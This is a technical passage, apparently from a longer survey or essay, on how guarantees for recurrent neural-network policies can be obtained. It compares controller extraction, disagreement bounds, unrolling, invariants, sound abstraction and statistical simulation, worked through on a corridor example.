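If its memory update were random, the controller could keep both transitions and switch to the wrong node with probability 0.0003 in each cell. Given unlimited data, its probability of success would then equal the network's. But it could fail in corridors of any length, whereas the network fails only in corridors longer than 100 cells.

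| Policy | Probability of success | Meets P≥0.999 (◇ goal)? |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.9970 | no |
| Quantized network | 1 | yes |
| Two nodes, common transition only | 1 | yes |
| Two nodes, rare transition only | 0.5 | no |
| Two nodes, random memory update | 0.9970 | no |
| 102 nodes | 0.9970 | no |

In the corridor, Carr and colleagues' decision to use only deterministic memory updates would determine whether the controller passes. A conflict in the table is therefore worth investigating before verification, because it means the network's memory contains information the codes leave out.

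### Limiting the difference

If the two policies rarely disagree, the controller's guarantee still limits how badly the network can do. The disagreement at step t, written dₜ, is the total-variation distance (defined in the previous section) between the two policies' action probabilities given the same history up to that step. If the controller updates its memory at random, its action probabilities are first averaged over the nodes it could be in after that history.

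We can imagine running the two policies side by side in two copies of the environment, drawing their actions together at each step so that they match as often as possible. For example, if the network turns left with probability 0.9 and the controller with probability 0.8, we can use one random number between 0 and 1 for both. The network turns left if the number is below 0.9, and the controller turns left if it is below 0.8. Each policy then turns left with the correct probability, and they differ only if the number falls between 0.8 and 0.9, which happens with probability 0.1, the value of dₜ. The same is possible with more than two actions.

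As long as the actions match, both copies of the environment can move to the same next state, so the two runs stay identical until the first disagreement. Up to that point, their shared history is one that the network itself produced. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most the average of dₜ over the network's runs. If the actions never differ, any event E, such as reaching the goal, happens in both runs or in neither. Adding up the steps gives

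|P_net(E) − P_con(E)| ≤ P(the actions ever differ) ≤ E_net[d₀ + d₁ + d₂ + …],

where E_net is the average over the network's runs.

Sums of this kind are standard in imitation learning theory. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023), for example, uses one to compare a demonstrator's policy with a slightly altered version of it.

In the corridor, the drifting network and the two-node controller agree at every step except at the junction when the sign was left and the corridor is longer than 100 cells, where dₜ is 1. The expected sum of dₜ is therefore ½ · 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.00296. The controller succeeds with probability 1, so the network must succeed with probability at least 0.9970, which is its true success probability. This proves P≥0.99 (◇ goal) for the network, but not P≥0.999 (◇ goal).

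For a more typical case, suppose the distance is at most 0.001 after every history and the network's runs last 50 steps on average. The bound is then 0.001 · 50 = 0.05. If the model checker computes a success probability of 0.97 for the controller, the network succeeds with probability at least 0.92 and meets a requirement of 0.9. If the controller's probability is only 0.93, the bound guarantees 0.88 for the network, which doesn't establish whether the network meets the requirement.

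The bound weakens as runs get longer. With the same distance and an average of 1,000 steps, it is 1 and therefore uninformative. In the driving example from the previous section, the controller agreed with the network 99 per cent of the time on the network's runs, but over 200 steps the sum is 2, so the bound is uninformative there too.

Tasks that never end are harder still, because even a tiny constant distance at each step adds up to infinity. For example, suppose the controller never makes a mistake, but the network makes a fatal one with probability 0.001 at each step. The controller can then keep visiting two places forever with probability 1, while the network does so with probability 0.

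### Rewards and cloned controllers

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) derives a similar bound for rewards. It defines ρ as the probability that, at some point in a run of one policy, the other would have chosen a different action. If the total reward of a run always lies between 0 and R, the expected rewards of the two policies differ by at most R · ρ. The paper proves this for MDPs, but it also applies to a POMDP if one treats each history as a state. The bound does not help when the total penalty has no upper limit, as can happen when the agent receives a penalty for every step until it reaches its target.

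ρ is the same whichever of the two policies produces the runs, so one can replay the controller's runs on the network instead. However, Foster and colleagues draw the two actions independently, so two identical policies that each toss a fair coin would disagree half the time, even though dₜ is 0. For networks that choose their actions at random, the sum of distances is usually the better measure.

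ρ also avoids some double counting. Suppose the two policies disagree in only 1 per cent of runs, but for 50 steps in each of them. The expected sum is then 0.5, while the probability that they ever disagree is 0.01.

Foster and colleagues also prove a result that seems to solve the transfer problem in advance. It concerns cloning, where one chooses the policy from a finite set Π that gives the highest probability to the recorded actions. If the original policy is deterministic and belongs to Π, then after n recorded runs, with confidence 1 − δ, the clone earns at most

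8R · ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

less than the original. By the counting formula given earlier, there are 6¹⁰ deterministic two-node controllers for the corridor, or about 60 million. With 10,000 runs and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 0.017, and more runs would make it as small as one likes.

The result requires the original policy to belong to Π. It does not apply to the drifting network, because no two-node controller reproduces that network. To apply the result to other networks, one would have to know that the network behaves exactly like some controller of the chosen size, which is close to what one wanted to prove. For random policies, the bound also shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs.

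The bound is also one-sided. It limits how much worse the clone can be than the network, but a guarantee for the network requires a limit on how much better the clone can be.

### Why sampling gives only statistical confidence

Computing the expected sum of distances exactly is as hard as computing the network's probability of success. Each distance depends on the hidden state, so the calculation involves the same infinite system of equations. In practice, one would estimate the expected sum by averaging over sampled runs.

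A simple average of the sums can be misleading because the sample may contain none of the rare runs with large disagreement. If one run in 10,000 contains 5,000 steps of complete disagreement, it adds 0.5 to the expected sum, but there is a 95 per cent chance that a sample of 512 runs will include no such run. It is safer to draw the actions together, as described above, and count the runs in which they ever differ. Each run then counts as 0 or 1, so standard confidence limits apply.

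If N independent runs contain no disagreement, then with 95 per cent confidence the probability of a disagreement is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N.

For 512 runs this is 0.0058. If the controller succeeds with probability 1, one can conclude that the network succeeds with probability at least 0.994. This is true of the drifting network, but it doesn't show whether the network meets the requirement of 0.999. Supporting that requirement at the same confidence would take 2,995 runs without a disagreement, and the drifting network would have only about a one in 7,000 chance of producing them.

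Even so, this is a weaker kind of guarantee than a model checker provides. If the true probability of disagreement is above the limit, up to 5 per cent of such samples will still contain no disagreement, and we can't tell from a sample whether it is one of them.

Counting the network's successes without using a controller also gives statistical confidence. The controller helps most when success is uncertain but disagreements are rare. Suppose the controller's exact probability of success is 0.6, and 2,000 runs contain no disagreement. The network's probability then lies within 0.0015 of 0.6, with 95 per cent confidence. Counting successes in 2,000 runs would leave a margin of about 0.021, 14 times as wide.

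Disagreements may not be very rare in practice. In drone-2-8-1, if the gap of 0.03 between Hudák and colleagues' networks and controllers is real, a typical network and its controller must disagree in at least 3 per cent of runs. The published results do not include the disagreement rate, so they cannot be turned into guarantees for the networks.

### Why exact comparison is hard

No algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network with rational weights and exact arithmetic, whether the network and a given controller always behave the same way. This follows from Siegelmann and Sontag's 1995 proof that such networks can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory.

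The construction stores a whole string of bits in one hidden unit. In the version that Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) give in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, the bits become the digits of a fraction in base 4. The string 101 is stored as

1/4 + 0/16 + 1/64 = 17/64.

To put another 1 in front of 101, the network divides its code, 17/64, by 4 and adds 1/4, which gives 81/256, the code for 1101. To remove the first bit, it reverses the calculation. One hidden unit can therefore act as a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end. Two stacks are enough to simulate a Turing machine, because they can hold the parts of its tape to the left and right of the current position.

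Marzouk and de la Higuera use this to prove that no algorithm can decide whether a recurrent language model is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton. A recurrent language model is a recurrent network that assigns probabilities to strings, and theirs use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged. The automaton in the proof has a single state, where it writes another "a" or stops, each with probability 1/2. The network does the same while simulating a Turing machine in its hidden units, and its probabilities change only if that machine halts. Deciding whether the two are equivalent would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved undecidable. So no algorithm can compute a distance between an arbitrary network of this kind and a probabilistic automaton either, since a distance of 0 would mean they are equivalent.

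The same argument works for a policy whose two actions are "continue" and "stop". But it concerns exact equivalence, and the difference it relies on can be too small to matter in practice. If the simulated machine halts after 100 steps, a run lasts long enough to be affected with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. The theorem also doesn't mean that every network is hard to compare. A few lines of arithmetic were enough for the drifting corridor network.

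The theorem also does not cover the LSTM and GRU networks used in the verification papers. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) repeats the results for ReLU networks and leaves those two architectures to future work.

Marzouk and de la Higuera show that a network and an automaton can be compared approximately if the network's probabilities for all strings add up to 1. An algorithm can then decide whether any string's probability differs between the two by more than a given amount c. The algorithm lists strings until the remaining ones have a total probability below c under both the network and the automaton, so none of the remaining strings can differ by more than c.

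But this measure is too weak for most specifications, because small differences can add up across many runs. Suppose one policy produces 1,000 different runs with probability 0.001 each, and all of them succeed. Another policy produces 1,000 other runs, also with probability 0.001 each, and all of them fail. No run's probability differs by more than 0.001 between the two policies, but their success probabilities are 1 and 0.

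The comparison is hard even for strings of limited length. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that checking exact agreement up to a given length is at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Deciding whether the network and the automaton assign some string probabilities that differ by more than c is NP-hard, and this result extends to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with finite precision. The network in the NP-hardness proof does not use its memory. The difficulty comes from the automaton, whose state transitions are random, like the memory updates of some controllers.

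Computers use finite precision, so an exact comparison is always possible in principle, and it may be practical for a very small network. With 32-bit numbers, the drifting network's memory would pass through more than 20 million values before rounding stopped the drift, and model checkers can handle chains of that size.

Hudák and colleagues' networks have far too many possible memory values to list one by one. Their LSTM layer carries two vectors of 32 numbers from step to step, which at 32 bits per number allows 2²⁰⁴⁸ memory values, or about 10⁶¹⁶. A run visits only a tiny fraction of them, but nobody knows in advance which ones a rare history will reach. Methods that verify the network directly therefore have to avoid listing them.

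### Deploying the controller instead

Whether the guarantee transfers to the network matters only if someone intends to run the network. One can instead deploy the controller that the model checker examined. The guarantee then applies to the policy that chooses the actions, even if the controller imitates the network badly. In the corridor, deploying the controller would raise the probability of success from 0.9970 to 1.

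The verification papers also define their task this way. Carr and colleagues look for a finite-memory policy that meets the specification, and Hudák and colleagues look for the best finite-state controller. Both use the network to find good candidates, so neither method needs a guarantee for the network itself. This answer seems convincing to me for problems with a known model and finitely many observations.

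The main drawback is lower performance. On Hudák and colleagues' seven single-model problems, the controllers from the self-interpretable network performed about 1 to 5 per cent worse than the networks did in simulation. Whether that is acceptable depends on the task. In intercept-16, the loss is only 0.01, but one failure in 100 runs could be too many for a safety-critical system. The loss was much larger in Breakout and in some of the problems with many possible environments.

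An engineer may then have to choose between a network that seems better in simulation and a controller whose value is slightly lower but known exactly. Letting the controller overrule the network whenever they disagree would not combine their strengths. If both are deterministic, the system always takes the controller's action.

A controller also needs a finite list of observations. It cannot handle a camera image, for example, unless another system first converts the image into one of the model's observations, and the model must then include any errors that system makes. The controller is also not always smaller than the network. In evade-n17, a three-node controller can require 3.3 million action probabilities, whereas an LSTM layer with 64 inputs and 32 units has about 12,400 parameters.

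The guarantee still depends on the environment model even if the controller is deployed instead of the network. If the agent's camera misreads the corridor sign in 1 per cent of runs and the model leaves this out, the controller's real probability of success is 0.99 instead of 1, below the required 0.999.

The same side-by-side argument as before bounds the effect of such errors, this time by comparing the modelled and the real environment under one policy. The probability of an event differs between the two by at most the expected sum, over a run, of the distances between their transition probabilities. If these distances are at most 0.001 and runs last 50 steps on average, the verified probability is off by at most 0.05.

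Some policies are much less sensitive to model errors than this bound implies. Suppose the real chance of reaching the junction from a corridor cell is 0.04 instead of 0.05, so that the average corridor has 25 cells instead of 20. The bound allows a difference of 0.2, but the two-node controller still succeeds with probability 1 because it stores the sign indefinitely. The drifting network's probability of success falls from 0.9970 to 0.9916. If the average corridor has 50 cells, it falls to 0.934.

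## Can the recurrent network itself be verified instead?

Yes, but the strongest results cover only small networks, and most of them cover only a few steps. The four main approaches are to copy the network once per time step and search all short runs, to find limits that the hidden state never crosses, to group hidden states into regions and allow for every possible move between them, and to simulate the network and accept statistical confidence. The result applies to the network itself, so there is no need to show that it transfers from a controller.

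### Unrolling the network over a few steps

A recurrent network run for n steps can be unrolled into an equivalent feedforward network made of n copies of it, each passing its hidden state to the next. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, use this unrolling to check an agent together with its environment. They encode the network, the environment and the negation of the requirement as constraints, and a solver searches for a run that satisfies them all and so violates the requirement. If none exists, the requirement holds for every n-step run from every allowed starting state.

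The method needs networks with ReLU units. The function y = max(0, x) consists of two straight pieces, so a variable δ that is either 0 or 1 can select the piece:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ Mδ, y ≤ x + M(1 − δ),

where M is larger than any value x can take, positive or negative. If δ = 1, the constraints force y = x, and if δ = 0, they force y = 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which has linear constraints and both continuous and whole-number variables. Solvers for such programs are very good, but every unit adds a yes-or-no choice at every step. With 16 units and eight steps there are already 2¹²⁸ combinations, and the solver has to rule out most of them without trying them individually.

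Akintunde and colleagues tested a policy with 16 hidden units meant to keep a pendulum upright. They asked whether the pendulum could lean too far to one side after up to eight steps. In one failure they found, the pendulum started upright and at rest, and the agent pushed it the same way three times in a row until it passed the limit. The slowest query took 32 seconds with one way of feeding the inputs into the copies and 693 seconds with the other.

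Their method adds a new unrolling of the whole history at each step, so eight steps need 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the network. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, avoid this repetition by reusing the constraints that already describe the previous hidden state. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, then reduced the number of yes-or-no choices. They compared all three methods by checking whether a simulated moon lander's angle stays within a limit after a given number of steps. The lander's policy had two recurrent layers of 32 units. The table shows the range of times, in seconds, for three limits.

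| Steps | 2019 method | 2023 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | at most 0.1 |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–15 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

Hosseini and colleagues describe their method as around an order of magnitude faster than the 2023 method for longer runs, but at ten steps it is only about four times faster.

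The 2025 method starts with a quick calculation called bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, one step at a time. If the limits show that a unit's input is never negative, then δ must be 1 and the solver has one choice fewer. On its own, bound propagation can be far too cautious. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1 and whose memory z starts at 0:

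y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), zₜ = ReLU(zₜ₋₁ + y₁ − y₂).

Because y₁ is never larger than y₂, z stays at 0. However, the upper limit for z rises by 1 at every step and reaches 3 after three steps, because it is calculated from the largest possible y₁, which is 1, and the smallest possible y₂, which is 0, as if the two were unrelated. The full set of constraints preserves the connection between them.

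Ten steps can be too few to check a policy with memory. The drifting corridor network from the previous section forgets a left sign only after 100 corridor cells, so a ten-step unrolling would not reveal this failure. These methods also use environment models that list the possible next states without their probabilities, so they can show whether a failure is possible, but not that it happens in 0.3 per cent of runs.

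LSTM and GRU layers are also difficult to verify because their activation functions are not piecewise linear. Hosseini and colleagues expect their approach to extend to LSTMs, but their experiments use only ReLU networks. Carr and colleagues cite the reliance on ReLU units and the exponential growth in computing time as a reason to extract a controller instead. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), the 2019 unrolling method still requires access to both the network and a model of the problem.

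### Finding limits that hold at every step

An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. To prove one, it is enough to show that the statement is true at the start and that, if it is true before a step, it is still true afterwards. This avoids having to copy the network for each step, however long the run.

In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) look for invariants that bound each memory unit by a linear function of time. In their example, a unit adds an input between −3 and 3 to its memory m at each step and replaces negative results with 0. The proposed invariant is that m ≤ 3(t − 1) before step t. It holds at step 1 because the memory starts at 0. If it holds before step t, the new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it also holds before step t + 1. The output therefore cannot exceed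 15 after five steps.

The program has to find the slope of the line, here 3, by itself. If the one-step proof fails, the line is too tight and the program raises the slope. If the proof succeeds but the line is too loose to establish the requirement, the program lowers the slope. When several memory units influence each other, changing one slope can invalidate another, so a mixed-integer program chooses all the starting slopes together.

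On one small network, Jacoby and colleagues proved a property over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the 2019 unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours. They then tested whether tiny changes to a recording could make speaker-recognition networks prefer the second most likely speaker. The six networks had about 220 neurons each, with two to eight memory units per recurrent layer. They proved this was impossible in 1,919 of 2,850 cases, or 67 per cent. The other 931 remained open, since a proof can fail when the straight-line bounds on the memory are too loose, even if the property holds. Proofs succeeded less often on longer recordings, because the bounds keep spreading apart even when the memory itself levels off.

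These networks do not act in an environment, and the user still has to set a maximum number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues removed both restrictions. They search for a set of pairs, each made of an environment state and a hidden state, that contains every starting pair and that no step can leave. One way to find such a set is to begin with the starting pairs and keep adding those reachable in one more step until there are no new ones.

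They tested this on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. For a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units, they proved that the pole stays within each of four angle limits forever, taking 5 to 12 seconds per limit. The proof applies to a piecewise-linear version of the physics. For a policy with one layer of 32 units, they proved the strictest limit in 41 seconds but ran out of time on two looser ones, even though these follow directly from it. Proof time is therefore a poor guide to how hard a requirement is for the policy to meet. They also proved that no algorithm can decide every question of this kind about unlimited runs.

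Invariants work well on the drifting corridor network. After a right sign, the inequality h ≤ −1 always holds, and it covers infinitely many hidden states. After a left sign and k corridor cells, the invariant is h ≥ 1 − 0.01k. Together with the corridor's known probabilities, the two invariants prove that the network succeeds with probability at least 0.9970, which is its exact success probability. A person can read these invariants off the network's definition. In a trained network with dozens of interacting memory units, the main difficulty is finding them.

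### Allowing for every move between regions

Like extraction, a sound abstraction divides the hidden states into finitely many groups, but it must keep every transition possible from any state in a group, including states that no recorded run has visited. Omlin and Giles's grid followed only one hidden state from each box.

Let R be a region of hidden states. For an environment state s, the tool finds all pairs (a, R′) such that some hidden state in R leads the network to take action a and move to region R′. If it cannot compute this set exactly, it may include too many pairs but never too few. The lowest possible probability of reaching the goal then satisfies

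x_min(s, R) = min over (a, R′) of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · x_min(s′, R′),

where the sum covers all next states s′. Replacing min by max gives the highest possible probability. These are the equations of an ordinary MDP in which an opponent or a helper picks the pair at each step. The network's real move is always one of the available pairs, so its true probability lies between the two results. For a policy that chooses its actions at random, the tool would also need limits on the action probabilities in each region.

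The drifting network's memory h can be split into three regions: above 0.5, from −0.5 to 0.5, and below −0.5. After a right sign, the memory stays in the bottom region and the agent always turns correctly. After a left sign, it starts in the top region. One corridor cell lowers h by 0.01, which leaves most values in the top region but moves a value such as 0.505 into the middle region. The opponent can therefore move the memory to the middle region in the first cell. That region contains both positive and negative values, so the opponent can also choose a right turn at the junction. The agent then fails after every left sign, and the lower limit is 0.5. The helper keeps the memory in the top region for ever, so the upper limit is 1.

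Using the exact starting value raises the lower limit slightly. After a left sign, h is exactly 1, so after one corridor cell it is 0.99 and certainly still in the top region. Runs with a single corridor cell therefore count as successes, and the lower limit becomes ½ + ½ · 0.05 = 0.525.

Narrower regions help more. The next table uses regions of equal width that start at 0, plus one region for all negative values.

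| Width of regions | Number of regions | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 0.701 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 52 | 0.962 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 102 | 0.9970 | 0.9970 |

With a width of 0.02, the opponent can make the memory drop one region per cell, twice as fast as the real memory, so the agent forgets the sign after 50 cells instead of 100. This is still enough to prove P≥0.9 (◇ goal). At a width of 0.01, each region moves exactly onto the next one, so the opponent has no choices left and the result is exact. It proves P≥0.99 (◇ goal) and refutes P≥0.999 (◇ goal), which none of the wider regions can do.

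The two-node controller from the previous section gives a precise value of 1, which is wrong for the network. A sound abstraction with the same two regions, one on each side of 0, gives a correct range, but 0.5 to 1 is so wide that it is almost useless. The results differ because of the rare transition that loses the sign. A method that selects transitions by their frequency in the recordings drops it, while a sound abstraction lets the opponent use it at every step.

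The number of regions is the main obstacle. The LSTM layers in Hudák and colleagues' experiments carry 64 numbers from step to step. Splitting the range of each number in half gives 2⁶⁴ regions, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and even that division would probably be much too coarse. A tool needs to consider only the regions it reaches, but excess transitions lead it to regions the network never visits. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) also warn in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the approximations may include hidden states that no real history produces, which can cause false alarms.

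The closest precedent is Edoardo Bacci and David Parker's 2020 work on probabilistic guarantees for policies without memory. Marzari and colleagues' survey includes no version of this work for recurrent policies. Only two methods in the survey's main table cover recurrent networks: α,β-CROWN, a tool that bounds single decisions, and Carr and colleagues' extraction method.

### Simulating the network

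Statistical model checking runs the network in the model many times and counts how often it meets the requirement. If the runs are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is always sufficient. To be within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, one needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Simulation needs ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445, runs for an error of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence. This number does not depend on the size of the network, the type of memory or the number of environment states, so simulation scales better than any of the other methods.

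However, reducing the error to 0.001 requires about 1.84 million runs. An estimate of 0.997 with a margin of 0.01 supports a requirement of 0.98 but is too imprecise to show whether one of 0.99 or 0.999 is met. Hoeffding's formula also requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare, because it does not use the fact that nearly all runs have the same outcome. The confidence limits from the previous section need far fewer runs in such cases, but even they cannot rule out a failure too rare to appear in the sample.

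Long runs cause a different problem, because a simulation has to stop somewhere. Suppose it stops every corridor run after 100 cells. By then 0.6 per cent of the runs are still going, and all the others have succeeded. Counting the unfinished runs as failures gives a success probability of 0.9941, and counting them as successes gives 1. The true value, 0.9970, lies in between, but extra runs would not narrow the gap, since all the drifting network's failures come after the cutoff.

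For tasks that never end, a finite run may prove nothing. For example, an agent that has to keep visiting two places for ever might have a 0.00001 probability of making a fatal mistake at each step. About 99 per cent of its 1,000-step runs would contain no mistake, although it is certain to fail eventually. Model checking a finite-state controller would reveal such a flaw.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) sample hidden states instead of runs. They fix a situation, such as standing in front of an obstacle, and estimate what share of the network's possible hidden states would lead to a bad action there. During training, they record which hidden states occur in which environment states and use these records to train a classifier that recognises plausible combinations. They then draw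 hidden states at random, discard those the classifier rejects, and run the policy on the rest.

In their navigation tests, the bad action was one leading to a collision. The baseline computes the share with a solver. The last two columns show their method with a million samples at 99 per cent confidence.

| Grid | GRU units | Solver-based baseline | Random vectors, no classifier | With classifier | Margin of error (percentage points) |
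|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.44% | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.0 |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1.05 |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | no result in 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% | 2.61 |

The baseline took 223 seconds on the smallest grid and 1,051 on the next, while the sampling method took less than 0.03 seconds on each. The largest networks tested had 32 GRU units, in a task where two agents push a box together. In the column without a classifier, impossible hidden states raise the apparent share of collisions on the smallest grid from about 1 per cent to 24 per cent. On the largest grid, the margin of error is greater than the estimate, so the result is compatible with no violations.

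This share can be much higher than the probability that a run fails. At the junction after a left sign, the drifting network could have 200 different hidden states in corridors of up to 200 cells, and half of them lead to a wrong turn. The share would therefore be 50 per cent, yet the network would almost always succeed, because only 0.6 per cent of runs with a left sign reach a state that leads to a wrong turn.

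The error bound also needs careful reading because it concerns the share of all hidden vectors, while the percentages in the navigation tests are shares of the roughly one in eight vectors that the classifier accepted. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that the results depend on how well the training runs covered the possible histories. A hidden state that arises only after an unusually long corridor could easily be missing from the records, and the classifier might then reject it as impossible.

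### How these methods compare with extraction

The methods differ in which object they check, in the kind of guarantee they give, and in what limits their size.

| Method | Object | Guarantee | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | network | no violation within a fixed number of steps | two layers of 32 units, 10 steps |
| Invariants | network | no violation at any time | two layers of 16 units |
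| Sound abstraction | network | lower and upper limits on a probability | no recurrent policy in the 2026 survey |
| Simulation | network | estimated probability with statistical confidence | 32-unit LSTM, 520,000 environment states |
| Extraction | controller | exact probability | at least 810,000 environment states |

The networks are all of similar size, since Hudák and colleagues' LSTM layers also have 32 units, but the methods scale differently with run length. Unrolling becomes harder with every additional step, whereas a model checker examines the same pairs of environment state and memory node however long the runs last. However, unrolling and invariants can handle continuous quantities such as a pendulum's angle. To use extraction on such a system, someone would first have to build and justify a finite model of it.

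Marzari and colleagues class Carr and colleagues' extraction method as "step-wise" with a probabilistic guarantee, which is misleading because the model checker analyses whole runs and its result is exact for the controller. Marzari and Marchesini also object that extraction scales exponentially with the size of the hidden state. The number of possible codes does grow exponentially, but a network may use very few of them, as Koul and colleagues found in Pong. Extraction stays small because it follows only the histories in its samples, which is also why its result does not cover the network.

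One could combine the two approaches by using the codes from extraction as the regions of a sound abstraction. If the resulting range were too wide, one could use the transitions responsible to choose which codes to split, such as the one that covers both a fresh memory of the sign and a nearly forgotten one. Computing every possible transition of a large LSTM would still be difficult. None of the papers on direct verification compares its method with extraction on the same policy, and Marzari and colleagues report that there are still no standard benchmarks for verifying behaviour over many steps.
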